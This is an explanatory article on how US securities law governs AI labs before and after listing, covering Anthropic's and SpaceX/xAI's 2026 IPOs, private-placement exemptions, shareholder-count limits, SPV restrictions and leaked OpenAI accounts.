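# Public companies and private AI labs: how disclosure, audit and enforcement change when a firm lists

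## What makes a company public, and which AI labs are

In the United States, a public company's shares trade on a stock exchange, and the company must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale and trading of shares. A private company's shares do not trade publicly, and it does not have to file those reports. Size has little to do with whether a company is public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was valued at $852 billion in June 2026 and had still not told the public how much money it was making, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

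Most frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, developed as private companies. Two of them listed on the American stock market in 2026. xAI did so in June as part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. A listed company must disclose information and hire outside auditors, and shareholders and the SEC gain new ways to pursue it if it misleads them. Congress built this system to protect people who buy shares, and how far it holds an AI lab to account depends a good deal on that purpose.

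### Shares and who gets the money

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder has a claim on whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else it owes, and usually a vote on who sits on the board of directors. A company raises money by creating new shares and selling them. When investors later trade those shares among themselves, the company receives nothing.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) reported that its IPO closed on 20 November 2026, with buyers taking 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Anthropic sold most of these as new shares and received about $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million and kept the proceeds. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled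 off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic received none of the profit made by investors who bought at $83 and sold that day.

Listing appeals to AI labs because of the amount of money they could raise. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", which matters to a business whose main expense is computing power. To raise money there, a lab has to meet disclosure requirements.

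### The bargain of 1933 and 1934

American securities law dates from the aftermath of the 1929 crash. In 1933 a House committee estimated that investors had bought about $50 billion of new securities in the decade after the First World War, and that half had become worthless. Congress responded with two statutes.

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from selling shares to the public until it has registered them, which means filing a prescribed set of information and waiting for the filing to take effect. For a first offering, the company files Form S-1, which consists mainly of the prospectus given to investors. If the filing contains a false statement about something important, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters (the banks that take the shares from the company and sell them on). The company is liable even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. The act also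 has exemptions for sales to selected investors, which the labs used to raise money while they were private.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and requires a company with listed shares to keep reporting for as long as they stay listed, so that people who buy shares years later also have information to go on. The act is also the source of the general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. That ban covers private companies' shares too, so a private lab that lies to its investors breaks federal law, although it has no general duty to tell the public anything.

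Anthropic's listing shows how the 1933 act works in practice. On 1 June 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, which gave it the option of listing once the SEC had finished its review. The SEC's staff read such a draft, write to the company about any disclosure that looks incomplete or unclear, and then read the amended version. The company can keep the draft confidential at first but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective and Anthropic (2026) announced the offering price. Trading began the next morning.

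The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether the business is sound or the price fair, so an "effective" registration is not an approval. The 1933 act makes it unlawful to tell a buyer that the SEC has made such a judgment. A company with huge losses, an unproven product and a single dominant shareholder may list, provided it describes all three. European rules share the principle. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) carries a warning that the German regulator's approval of its European prospectus "should not be understood as an endorsement of the securities".

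Congress could instead have adopted the approach of a number of American states, which from 1911 had reviewed offerings on their merits and rejected those that officials thought unfair or too risky. Massachusetts was still doing this in 1980, when it barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's IPO because it considered them too expensive. In 1996 Congress took this power away from the states for shares on the main national exchanges. The Apple episode is a decent argument for the federal approach, since officials have no special skill at picking companies. Critics of disclosure usually say that hardly anyone reads a prospectus. Its defenders answer that professional investors do, and that what they learn moves the price everyone else pays. That seems right for facts that bear on the price, but the argument doesn't apply to other facts.

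The SEC governs what a public company tells its investors, but it has no say in whether a lab trains or releases a particular model. Friar therefore overstated its role when she described life as a public company by saying that "the SEC is governing you".

### What "material" means

No company can disclose everything, so much of the law turns on whether a fact is material. Two Supreme Court cases supply the definition.

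*TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) arose from a takeover. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares from its founding family and placed nominees on TSC's board, which then proposed selling TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders for their votes left out facts about how much control National already had. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was far too low, because almost anything might be important to someone, and managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. It held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the Court said, the missing fact must be likely to have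 significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to people buying and selling shares, and to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to Combustion Engineering, which then bought it at $46 a share. Some shareholders had sold for less in the meantime, and they sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two companies agree on the deal's price and structure. The Court disagreed and told judges to weigh the probability that the event will occur against its magnitude for the company.

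As a rough illustration, if a company worth $1.5 trillion faces a 1% chance of losing a third of its value, the expected loss is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. Many investors would want to know about that risk even though the loss will probably never happen. The Court set no numerical threshold, and a judge would consider the circumstances as well as the expected loss.

A company does not have to publish material information as soon as it knows it. The Supreme Court also held in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, arising from a source such as a required form or an earlier statement that would mislead without the missing fact. Basic got into trouble because it denied the talks, and the case would have been very different if it had declined to comment.

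The test also measures importance to investors, so the result depends on the company's size. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of stealing their work to train its models. *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (Cousins, 2026) cites experts who suggest that losing the case in court could have crippled or ended the company. The settlement is 0.1% of the $1.5 trillion at which the IPO price valued Anthropic. The SEC's staff have long warned companies against relying on percentages alone, because a small sum can be material if, for instance, it conceals a crime. Still, harm to outsiders counts mostly through what it may cost the company in lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A model flaw that hurts outsiders but costs its maker little can therefore be immaterial.

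### Investors, regulators and everyone else

"Accountability" therefore means different things depending on who is asking.

Investors want to know whether the shares are worth the price. Congress wrote the securities acts for them, and they are the ones who can sue when a prospectus is false.

Regulators check whether companies obey particular laws, such as those on consumer protection or banking. The SEC focuses on how investors are treated, but many other regulators can act against a company whether or not it is listed. For example, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, while the company was private, alleging that it had knowingly marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. OpenAI replied that it had "industry leading protections" in place.

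The wider public includes people who use the models, people whose writing went into them, and people who would suffer if someone misused one. Most will never deliberately buy a share in a lab, but they still benefit from securities law because anyone can read a public filing, including journalists and legislators. Deutsche Bank's researchers, whom Cousins cites, expect listings to "finally illuminate the business models" of companies that have so far disclosed little. Investors need that information, but other people may worry about what a model might do to a power grid, or how much wealth the industry is concentrating in a few hands. They will find answers in a filing only where the same fact also matters to the share price or a specific rule requires its disclosure.

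Investors and the general public now overlap somewhat more. According to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026), Nasdaq, FTSE Russell and other index firms agreed to fast-track SpaceX into their indexes, so funds that track those indexes, including retirement funds, would have to buy the shares. Many Americans therefore became part-owners of an AI lab without deciding to. The law protects them as savers but gives them no extra protection as people affected by the technology.

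### Where the labs stand

SpaceX was the first of the two American companies to list. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. Four months later, SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each.

Reports give two figures for the amount each IPO raised. Underwriters usually get an option to buy extra shares at the IPO price, 15% more in both of these cases, and the first headlines appear before they have used it. After underwriters used the option in full, SpaceX's total rose from $75 billion to about $85.7 billion, and Anthropic's rose from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic's IPO is the largest ever by either figure.

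Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares that week, at the same $83 a share, to seven technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not register that sale. A listed company can still use the exemptions for private sales.

The Straits Times called Anthropic the first major AI lab to go public. That is true only if one excludes xAI, which went public as part of a rocket company, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Zhipu and MiniMax were already trading in Hong Kong by July 2026, when *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) described the end of their lock-ups, the periods after a listing when early holders may not sell. Zhipu soon sought more money, this time HK$31.4 billion (roughly US$4 billion), according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026). Hong Kong has its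 own disclosure rules for listed companies, but listing there does not by itself require a company to report to the SEC. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was still private in October and aimed to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (Euronews, 2026).

OpenAI has started the process but has not yet listed. It announced its confidential draft on 8 June 2026 and said a listing might take a while because some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company". In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that the listing was expected in the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI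 was seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

| Lab | Company whose shares trade | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Public: Nasdaq since 19 November 2026; raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share ($93.5 billion with the underwriters' option) |
| xAI | SpaceX | Public through its parent: Nasdaq since 12 June 2026; raised $75 billion at $135 a share ($85.7 billion with the option) |
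| OpenAI | None | Private: confidential draft announced June 2026, listing expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Public through its parent: Google listed in 2004 |
| Meta's AI lab | Meta | Public through its parent: listed in 2012 |
| Zhipu AI | Zhipu AI | Public in Hong Kong, not in the US |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Public in Hong Kong, not in the US |
| Moonshot AI | None | Private: aiming for Hong Kong in early 2027 |

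AI labs inside larger public companies fall between public and private. Alphabet and Meta have filed reports with the SEC for years, but those reports cover the whole company, and so does the test of materiality. An event that would dominate a stand-alone lab's prospectus may matter little to shareholders in a parent that earns most of its money from advertising.

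## How AI labs raised billions without registering their shares

In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, more than any company had ever raised in an IPO. OpenAI did not publish a prospectus, and neither did Anthropic or xAI when they raised billions. Jia notes in *The LLM Public Offering* that the labs funded their growth almost entirely through venture capital and other private share sales.

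A company that wants to raise money on this scale and stay private must avoid two duties. The 1933 act requires it to register each sale of shares unless an exemption covers the sale. The 1934 act requires it to register the shares themselves and start filing regular reports once the number of shareholders passes a limit.

### Selling shares without a prospectus

The 1933 act exempts sales that do not involve a "public offering", but Congress never defined the phrase. The Supreme Court interpreted it in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). Ralston Purina, an animal-feed company, had offered shares to hundreds of its employees, including a stock clerk and a bakeshop foreman, and argued that an offer to its own staff was private. The Court rejected this argument because the exemption was for buyers who could "fend for themselves", and these employees had no access to the kind of information a prospectus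 contains.

This left companies guessing about which buyers could fend for themselves. In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, which gives companies firmer rules. Its most important part for large companies is Rule 506, which sets no limit on the amount raised and now has two versions.

Under Rule 506(b), a company may sell to any number of accredited investors, plus up to 35 other people who understand finance well enough to judge the investment. It may not advertise. If it sells to anyone who is not accredited, it must give that person financial statements and other written disclosure, so most companies sell only to accredited investors. Rule 506(c), which Congress ordered in 2012, allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this.

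In January 2011, Goldman Sachs planned to sell its wealthy clients up to $1.5 billion of Facebook shares through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that pools investors' money to hold shares in one company. After the press reported the plan, Goldman dropped its American clients from the deal because the coverage might have breached the advertising ban. Rule 506(c) would now permit that sale if Goldman verified its buyers.

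Under either version, the company sends the SEC a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. In its December 2024 notice, xAI disclosed that 97 investors had put in $6 billion, but did not name them.

An individual counts as accredited with an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 with a spouse) or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The SEC set the $200,000 and $1 million figures in 1982 and has never raised them. Wealth is a crude substitute for the Supreme Court's test, because someone who can afford a loss may still be unable to judge the risk of one. A technology company investing billions in a lab can insist on seeing the lab's accounts, but a dentist who invests $50,000 through an SPV usually can't, even though both are accredited.

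Until 1996, a company using a federal exemption also had to satisfy the securities law of each state where it had a buyer. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 ended the states' merit review of Rule 506 sales, as well as of shares on the main exchanges. States can still require a notice and a fee, and can still prosecute fraud.

The same law let private funds grow. NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* explains that a venture capital or private equity fund was previously limited to 100 investors if it wanted to avoid regulation as a mutual fund. It can now take money from any number, provided that each individual owns at least $5 million in investments and each institution at least $25 million. Larger funds can make the larger investments a lab needs once its first backers can no longer provide enough money.

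Labs pay staff partly in shares, and they need a separate exemption to do so because many employees would fail the test in *Ralston Purina*. Rule 701 covers shares and options that a private company issues under a written pay plan to its employees, directors and certain consultants. In any 12 months the company may issue up to $1 million, 15% of its total assets or 15% of the shares of that class, whichever is largest. If it issues more than $10 million in that time, it must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. Staff at a large lab may therefore be entitled to financial statements that the public can't see.

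### The limit on shareholders

Congress added Section 12(g) to the 1934 act in 1964 to bring widely held companies into the reporting system even if they never listed. The SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* sets out the present test. A company must register within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year if, on the last day of that year, it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of its shares has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. It then files the same kinds of reports as a listed company. Every frontier lab has far more than $10 million in assets, so only the number of holders matters.

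The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind. A company that passed it had to publish its accounts, which is much of the burden of listing, so it had less reason not to sell shares to the public. Google's founders told prospective shareholders in 2004 that the deadline for publishing accounts had hastened their decision to list. Facebook warned investors in early 2011 that it expected to pass 500 holders that year, and it listed in May 2012.

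The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012 raised the limit to its present level and excluded from the count most people who received their shares as pay. The exclusion covers the employee and, in some cases, family members, but the SEC explains that a company must count an outsider who buys those shares.

According to Widener Law's summary, a report that SEC staff wrote for Congress that October found that about 87% of the companies then reporting because of Section 12(g) would have fallen below the new limit.

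Giant private companies existed before the JOBS Act of 2012, which is sometimes credited with creating them. Investors valued Facebook at $50 billion in January 2011, under the old limit on shareholder numbers. The SEC had exempted staff stock options from the shareholder count in 2007, subject to conditions, so a private company could already have thousands of employees with a stake in it. State review of Rule 506 sales and the 100-investor cap on funds ended in 1996, and the practice of counting a fund as one shareholder dates from 1965. The JOBS Act mattered most once employees turned their options into shares, because it excluded those shares from the count, and they would otherwise have pushed a large startup over even the new limit.

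### How the count works

A holder of record is whoever appears as the owner on the company's own books. The federal rule, *Definition of securities “held of record”* (eCFR), counts a corporation, partnership or trust as one person, however many people have a stake in it. The SEC's staff confirmed in guidance reproduced by PwC (2008) that a company need not identify the ultimate owners behind its record holders. The SEC had first proposed counting customers whose shares are held in a broker's name, but it adopted the rule without that part, according to PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1*.

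Suppose a lab has one class of shares. Its recorded shareholders are 300 funds and companies, 4,000 current and former employees who received shares as pay, 60 outsiders who bought shares from employees, and six SPVs that each pool money from 400 people. All the outside investors are accredited, and none is counted twice.

| Owners on the lab's books | Ordinary count | Count if the anti-evasion rule applies to all six SPVs | Count before the JOBS Act |
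|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 funds and companies | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 4,000 employees | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 60 outsiders | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 SPVs with 2,400 investors | 6 | 2,400 | 6 |
| **Total** | **366** | **2,760** | **4,366** |
| **Limit** | **2,000** | **2,000** | **500** |

Under the ordinary rule this lab has 366 holders, even though more than 6,000 people have a stake in it, not counting those who invest through funds. It would also stay under the old limit of 500 if it could exclude its employees, so the employee exclusion helps a company like this more than the higher limit does.

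The middle column shows the effect of Rule 12g5-1(b)(3), which is meant to stop companies from manipulating the count. If a company knows, or has reason to know, that a form of holding is being used "primarily to circumvent" the registration requirement, it must count the people behind that form of holding. If the rule applies to all six SPVs, the lab has 2,760 holders and must register. If it applies to two of them, the lab has 1,164 holders (300 + 60 + 4 + 800) and can stay private.

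The word "primarily" makes the rule hard to use. Organisers usually set up an SPV to collect fees, and investors join because they can't buy a large enough block of shares alone. Keeping the lab's holder count low may be a welcome side effect, but the SEC would have to show that it was the main purpose and that the lab knew or should have known. The SEC's staff told Congress in 2012 that the agency and private litigants had seldom invoked the rule and that there was little precedent on its meaning. The staff asked for no new powers, although Widener Law notes their concern that SPVs pooling non-accredited investors could be hard to detect.

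The obvious fix would be to count the ultimate owners in every case. Investors petitioned the SEC about the record-holder definition in 2003, and Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, raised it again in 2021, but the SEC has not changed the ordinary rule. Companies can fairly object that they can't easily find out who owns an interest in a fund that owns an interest in an SPV. A rule could address that by requiring the SPV to report its number of investors.

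### Why Anthropic and OpenAI disowned SPV sales

By 2026 many people believed they owned part of Anthropic or OpenAI through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), but both companies told them they might own nothing.

Anthropic (2026) first published its warning in February. The company said that any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in its stock, without its board's approval "is void and will not be recognized on our books and records", and it barred SPVs from acquiring any of its shares. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) reported that the company updated the notice on 12 May to name eight firms. Two of them, the trading platforms Hiive and Forge, told Axios (*Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*, 2026) that they arranged only transfers the issuer had approved, and Forge asked Anthropic to remove its name. By October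 the notice named one firm, Unicorns Exchange.

OpenAI had stated its position earlier, in a notice dated 16 July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). IANS's *OpenAI warns against unauthorised equity transactions via various means, including SPVs* quoted the same wording that August. Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, instead dates both companies' announcements to 11 May 2026 in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles*. OpenAI said that a transfer without its written consent was void, and that its restrictions also covered tokens and "forward" contracts, which promise a buyer shares or their value at a later date.

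The ordinary holder count under Section 12(g) treats each SPV as one holder, so banning SPVs barely changes the number. The lab in the table would go from 366 holders to 360. Alon-Beck argues that SPVs helped the labs keep thousands of investors behind a small number of record holders, and that the labs objected only when they began to prepare for IPOs. A reader commenting on the newsletter OnlyCFO goes further and guesses that fear of the 2,000-holder limit was a primary reason for the notices, but wrongly assumes that the ordinary count includes the investors behind each SPV.

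The timing also fits this theory poorly. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus less than three weeks after it named the eight firms, and a company about to register has little reason to worry about a rule that would force it to register. The theory is somewhat more plausible for OpenAI, which issued its notice almost a year before it submitted its draft. Neither notice mentions the limit.

The limit may still have played some part. By controlling transfers, a lab keeps down the number of outsiders who buy directly from employees, and each of those buyers counts toward the limit. A public ban on SPVs might also help a lab argue that it wasn't part of any scheme to evade the limit, though a ban that names the firms involved is poor evidence that the lab didn't know about them.

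Alon-Beck's other explanation, a clean-up before listing, fits better. A company about to list wants a settled record of who owns it, and it doesn't want thousands of strangers suing over shares they never received. Fraud was also a problem, and Anthropic warned of sellers issuing fake stock certificates. The restrictions themselves were not unusual; Axios reported that most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock.

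It is less clear whether these restrictions would hold up. Some SPVs own no shares and have only a contract with an approved shareholder, an arrangement that a company would find nearly impossible to police. Delaware law also limits a company's power to restrict shares that people already own unless they agree. Axios expected Anthropic to enforce little, because the legal fight could have delayed its IPO. SpaceX reportedly had many SPVs among its shareholders and did not seem to mind them much.

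### Why fewer companies list

The labs stayed private for years when going public had become much rarer in the United States. Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013), in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone*, counted an average of 310 IPOs a year from 1980 to 2000 and 99 a year after that. A 2017 update by Gao and colleagues put the average for 2001 to 2016 at 108. The number of listed companies fell from more than 8,000 in 1996 to roughly 4,000 in 2024.

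SIFMA's *SEC Chair Atkins on Protecting Investors, Promoting Markets, Powering Growth* reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, blames the regulatory cost, litigation risk and complex governance that public companies face. The example usually given is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened audits and financial controls after the Enron scandal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Puzzle of Disappearing IPOs* (2020) lists the act among several rules of the early 2000s that may have made going public more expensive.

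Gao and colleagues tested that explanation and found "very little support" for it. IPOs had already collapsed in 2001, the year before the act, when the dot-com bubble burst. Regulation might still have prevented a recovery, but the fall was steepest among small firms, and small listed firms had been growing less profitable since well before 2002. Gao and colleagues argue that many founders stopped listing because a small firm with a good product now makes more money by selling itself to a large one, which can bring the product to market faster.

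*The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2020) examines the supply of private money. Of the startups that received their first financing in 1994, 26% eventually went public, a share that later groups did not approach. Ewens and Farre-Mensa test whether the 1996 law helped cause this change by comparing how funding changed after 1996 for late-stage and early-stage startups. Late-stage startups had the most to gain from the law because they raise larger sums from investors in more states. They find that late-stage startups gained more access to capital, including from investors outside their home state.

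The comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. In an appendix, Ewens and Farre-Mensa consider two ways this could fail: startups might have seen the law coming and changed their plans early, or industry lobbying might have produced the law. Showing that the law helped startups raise private money also doesn't show how many IPOs it prevented. Ewens and Farre-Mensa seem to have become more careful about that distinction. In their 2018 draft, they called the deregulation of the 1990s "a key driver" of the decline, while in the published paper they call the 1996 law "one of a number of factors". They see no failure in the IPO market itself. Founders like to keep control, and plentiful private money gave them the bargaining power to do so.

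In *The Breakdown of the Public-Private Divide in Securities Law* (2021), law professor George Georgiev also blames the loosening of private-market rules. Drawing on legal history rather than a statistical test, he argues that lawmakers relaxed one rule after another until a company could get much of what a listing offers without the duties that come with it.

Critics of Atkins point to the growth of Regulation D offerings, which raised $588 billion in nearly 14,000 offerings in 2009 and nearly $2.4 trillion in more than 34,000 in 2025. This growth is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison starts during a financial crisis, and the figures aren't adjusted for inflation. Investment funds also raised most of the money, and some of it may be counted twice, as when a venture fund raises $1 billion under Regulation D and then invests it in a lab under Regulation D. The growth is also consistent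 with Atkins's account, since companies avoiding heavy public rules would raise money privately too.

These explanations concern different companies, so they conflict less than their supporters suggest. Selling out to a larger firm may explain what happened to hundreds of small businesses a year, but it explains little about a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which few buyers could afford. The supply of private capital is a much better explanation of how such a lab could exist.

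The direct cost of regulation explains very little about why the labs stay private. One industry group told the SEC that periodic reporting costs about $650,000 a year. Even if a large company paid a hundred times that, the total would be $65 million, a small sum for a lab raising $40 billion. Atkins has a stronger argument about litigation. Secrecy may matter even more. The *CLS Blue Sky Blog* post includes the hypothesis that companies avoid IPOs because a prospectus reveals too much to competitors, and that this matters more when ideas and know-how make up more of a company's value, as they do at an AI lab.

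Private money had limits, however. SpaceX and Anthropic could have kept raising money under Rule 506, but they listed in the year their spending on computing power was higher than ever. This roughly fits Ewens and Farre-Mensa's account, in which companies list when they need more money than private investors can supply.

### Opening private markets to ordinary investors

The SEC may be about to increase that supply. In July, Atkins (2026) promised in *SEC Chair Comments on Commission’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* to make it easier for ordinary investors to invest in private markets, and on 30 September the SEC (2026) published its plans. The plans have two parts at different stages.

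The SEC has proposed new rules for regulated funds, the kind that ordinary people can buy. One would let more fund advisers take a share of the profits as their fee, as managers of private funds usually do. The SEC expects this would lead more of them to offer private-market strategies to the public. Another would change the rules for interval funds, which let investors cash out only at set times because their assets are hard to sell. The funds would have more freedom to choose those times. Advisor Perspectives' *Wall Street Regulator Moves to Expand Access to Private Funds* (2026) lists early-stage startups among the assets that more individuals could invest in as a result.

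The SEC has only asked for comments on changing who counts as an accredited investor. It is considering whether to include people with certain credentials, such as licensed public accountants or chartered financial analysts, whatever their wealth. It may also include anyone who passes an exam written by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026) reports that any adult could take the exam, which would cost about $100, last two hours and have roughly 75 questions. Passing an exam is arguably closer to the test in *Ralston Purina* than being wealthy is. But the Court cared about access to information as well as skill, and someone who passes would still have no right to see a lab's accounts.

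Both plans would also weaken Section 12(g) without changing it directly. A fund counts as one holder however many savers own it. Because Section 12(g) uses Regulation D's definition of an accredited investor, everyone who passed the exam would count only towards the limit of 2,000, and no longer towards the limit of 500. Atkins wants more companies to list, and the SEC has separately proposed lighter rules for those that do. If Ewens and Farre-Mensa are right, giving private companies access to ordinary investors' savings will work against that goal.

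## What outsiders could learn about labs that stayed private

Outsiders who could not demand a private lab's accounts have had to rely on leaks, figures the lab chose to share, its listed partners' SEC filings and, more recently, disclosures that AI laws require. They learned a good deal about OpenAI and Anthropic this way, but some of it was misleading and much of it came out by accident.

### OpenAI's $70 billion that became $50 billion

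In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion, a figure OpenAI had indicated to investors. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had since told investors the figure was almost $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter confirmed this to Reuters, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

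Annualized revenue, or run rate, is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a run rate of $50 billion implies revenue of about $4.2 billion in September. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue for the past year. OpenAI started 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion, but its revenue for all of 2025 was $13.07 billion.

In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) traced the $20 billion gap to another cause, sales through partners. Both labs sell access to their models through cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The customer pays the provider, which keeps a cut and passes on the rest. A lab that counts these sales gross records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while a lab that counts them net records only what it receives.

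Suppose a lab sells $100 of services directly and another $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $16, and has $150 of other costs.

| | Gross counting | Net counting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct sales | $100 | $100 |
| Sales through the provider | $100 | $84 |
| **Revenue** | **$200** | **$184** |
| Provider's cut, as an expense | $16 | $0 |
| Other costs | $150 | $150 |
| **Profit** | **$34** | **$34** |

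The lab makes the same profit either way, but it looks bigger under gross counting. It can't pick the method it prefers. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the method depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic counts partner sales gross, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, and both follow American accounting standards. OpenAI's $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate its revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two.

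That is a reasonable thing for investors to want, but the choice of method affects the two labs very differently. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid its cloud partners about 16% of what it earned through them, and that these sales made up half its revenue in 2025. Net counting would therefore cut Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, whereas gross counting raised OpenAI's by 40%, or $20 billion, to $70 billion. If OpenAI's partners had also kept 16%, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, which is more than OpenAI's total. If the change of method explains the whole gap, OpenAI's partners must have kept more than 29% of what they collected. Their share would be 29% if they had made all $70 billion of the sales, but OpenAI also sells a great deal directly.

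Counting revenue gross or net could change which lab looked larger. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July, or roughly $60 billion net if its sales mix was the same as in 2025. OpenAI's September figure was higher than Anthropic's July figure when both are counted gross, but lower when both are counted net. Anthropic had probably grown by September, so OpenAI may not have been ahead on either basis.

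*AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that shares in listed AI companies fell on the news. Investors who had never been able to buy OpenAI shares lost money over a revenue figure that OpenAI did not have to explain to them. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. A listed company that publishes adjusted revenue must also publish the standard figure and explain the difference.

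### The leaked accounts

Outsiders had far better information about OpenAI's 2025 results, because someone leaked its audited accounts. On 15 June 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its draft prospectus, the writer Ed Zitron published figures from the accounts. *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had also obtained copies. The audit made the accounts much more reliable than a run rate passed on by an unnamed source. A later section explains what an audit certifies.

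They showed $13.07 billion of revenue and about $34 billion of costs, of which research and development took $19.18 billion. Even so, commentators gave three different figures for the loss, all taken from the same accounts:

| Loss in 2025 | Amount | How it arises |
|---|---:|---|
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | Costs of running the business, minus revenue |
| Net loss | $60.35 billion | Adds a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, and some smaller items |
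| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $38.53 billion | Leaves out the $21.82 billion allotted to other owners |

The $41.55 billion charge was an accounting loss that involved no payment. Some investors held rights they could convert into shares, and under accounting rules, OpenAI had to treat those rights as something it owed. As the company became more valuable, so did the rights, and OpenAI had to record the increase as a loss.

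Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, used the third measure, which rose from $5.09 billion in 2024. The operating loss, a better guide to how the business was doing, grew about 2.4-fold. Zitron also described the $21.82 billion as costs that OpenAI had "removed", and said he was unsure what a similar item in the 2024 accounts meant. Such items normally assign part of a loss to other owners of the group's businesses, without removing any costs. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $3.37. Edwards mistakenly reported its operating losses per dollar of revenue, $1.60 and $2.37, as its spending.

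These mistakes are minor, and readers could correct them from the published figures. But readers couldn't check the rest of the accounts, because Zitron reported figures from the documents without publishing the documents in full.

The leak was most revealing about Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, about half its total costs. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, together paid OpenAI $1.17 billion, or 9% of its revenue. Anyone trying to judge how independent OpenAI is, or whether AI companies are mostly paying one another, would want those numbers every year, but outsiders got these because one source decided to share them.

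### What listed partners had to file

Labs buy computing from public companies and take investment from them, and those companies have to report to the SEC.

Amazon (2026) disclosed in its quarterly report for January to March that it had invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It valued that stake at about $74 billion, partly by its own estimate because some of its holdings had no market price. After the quarter ended, it invested another $5 billion and agreed to make up to $20 billion more available in stages as it delivered computing capacity to Anthropic. Much of that money could presumably come back to Amazon as payment for the computing.

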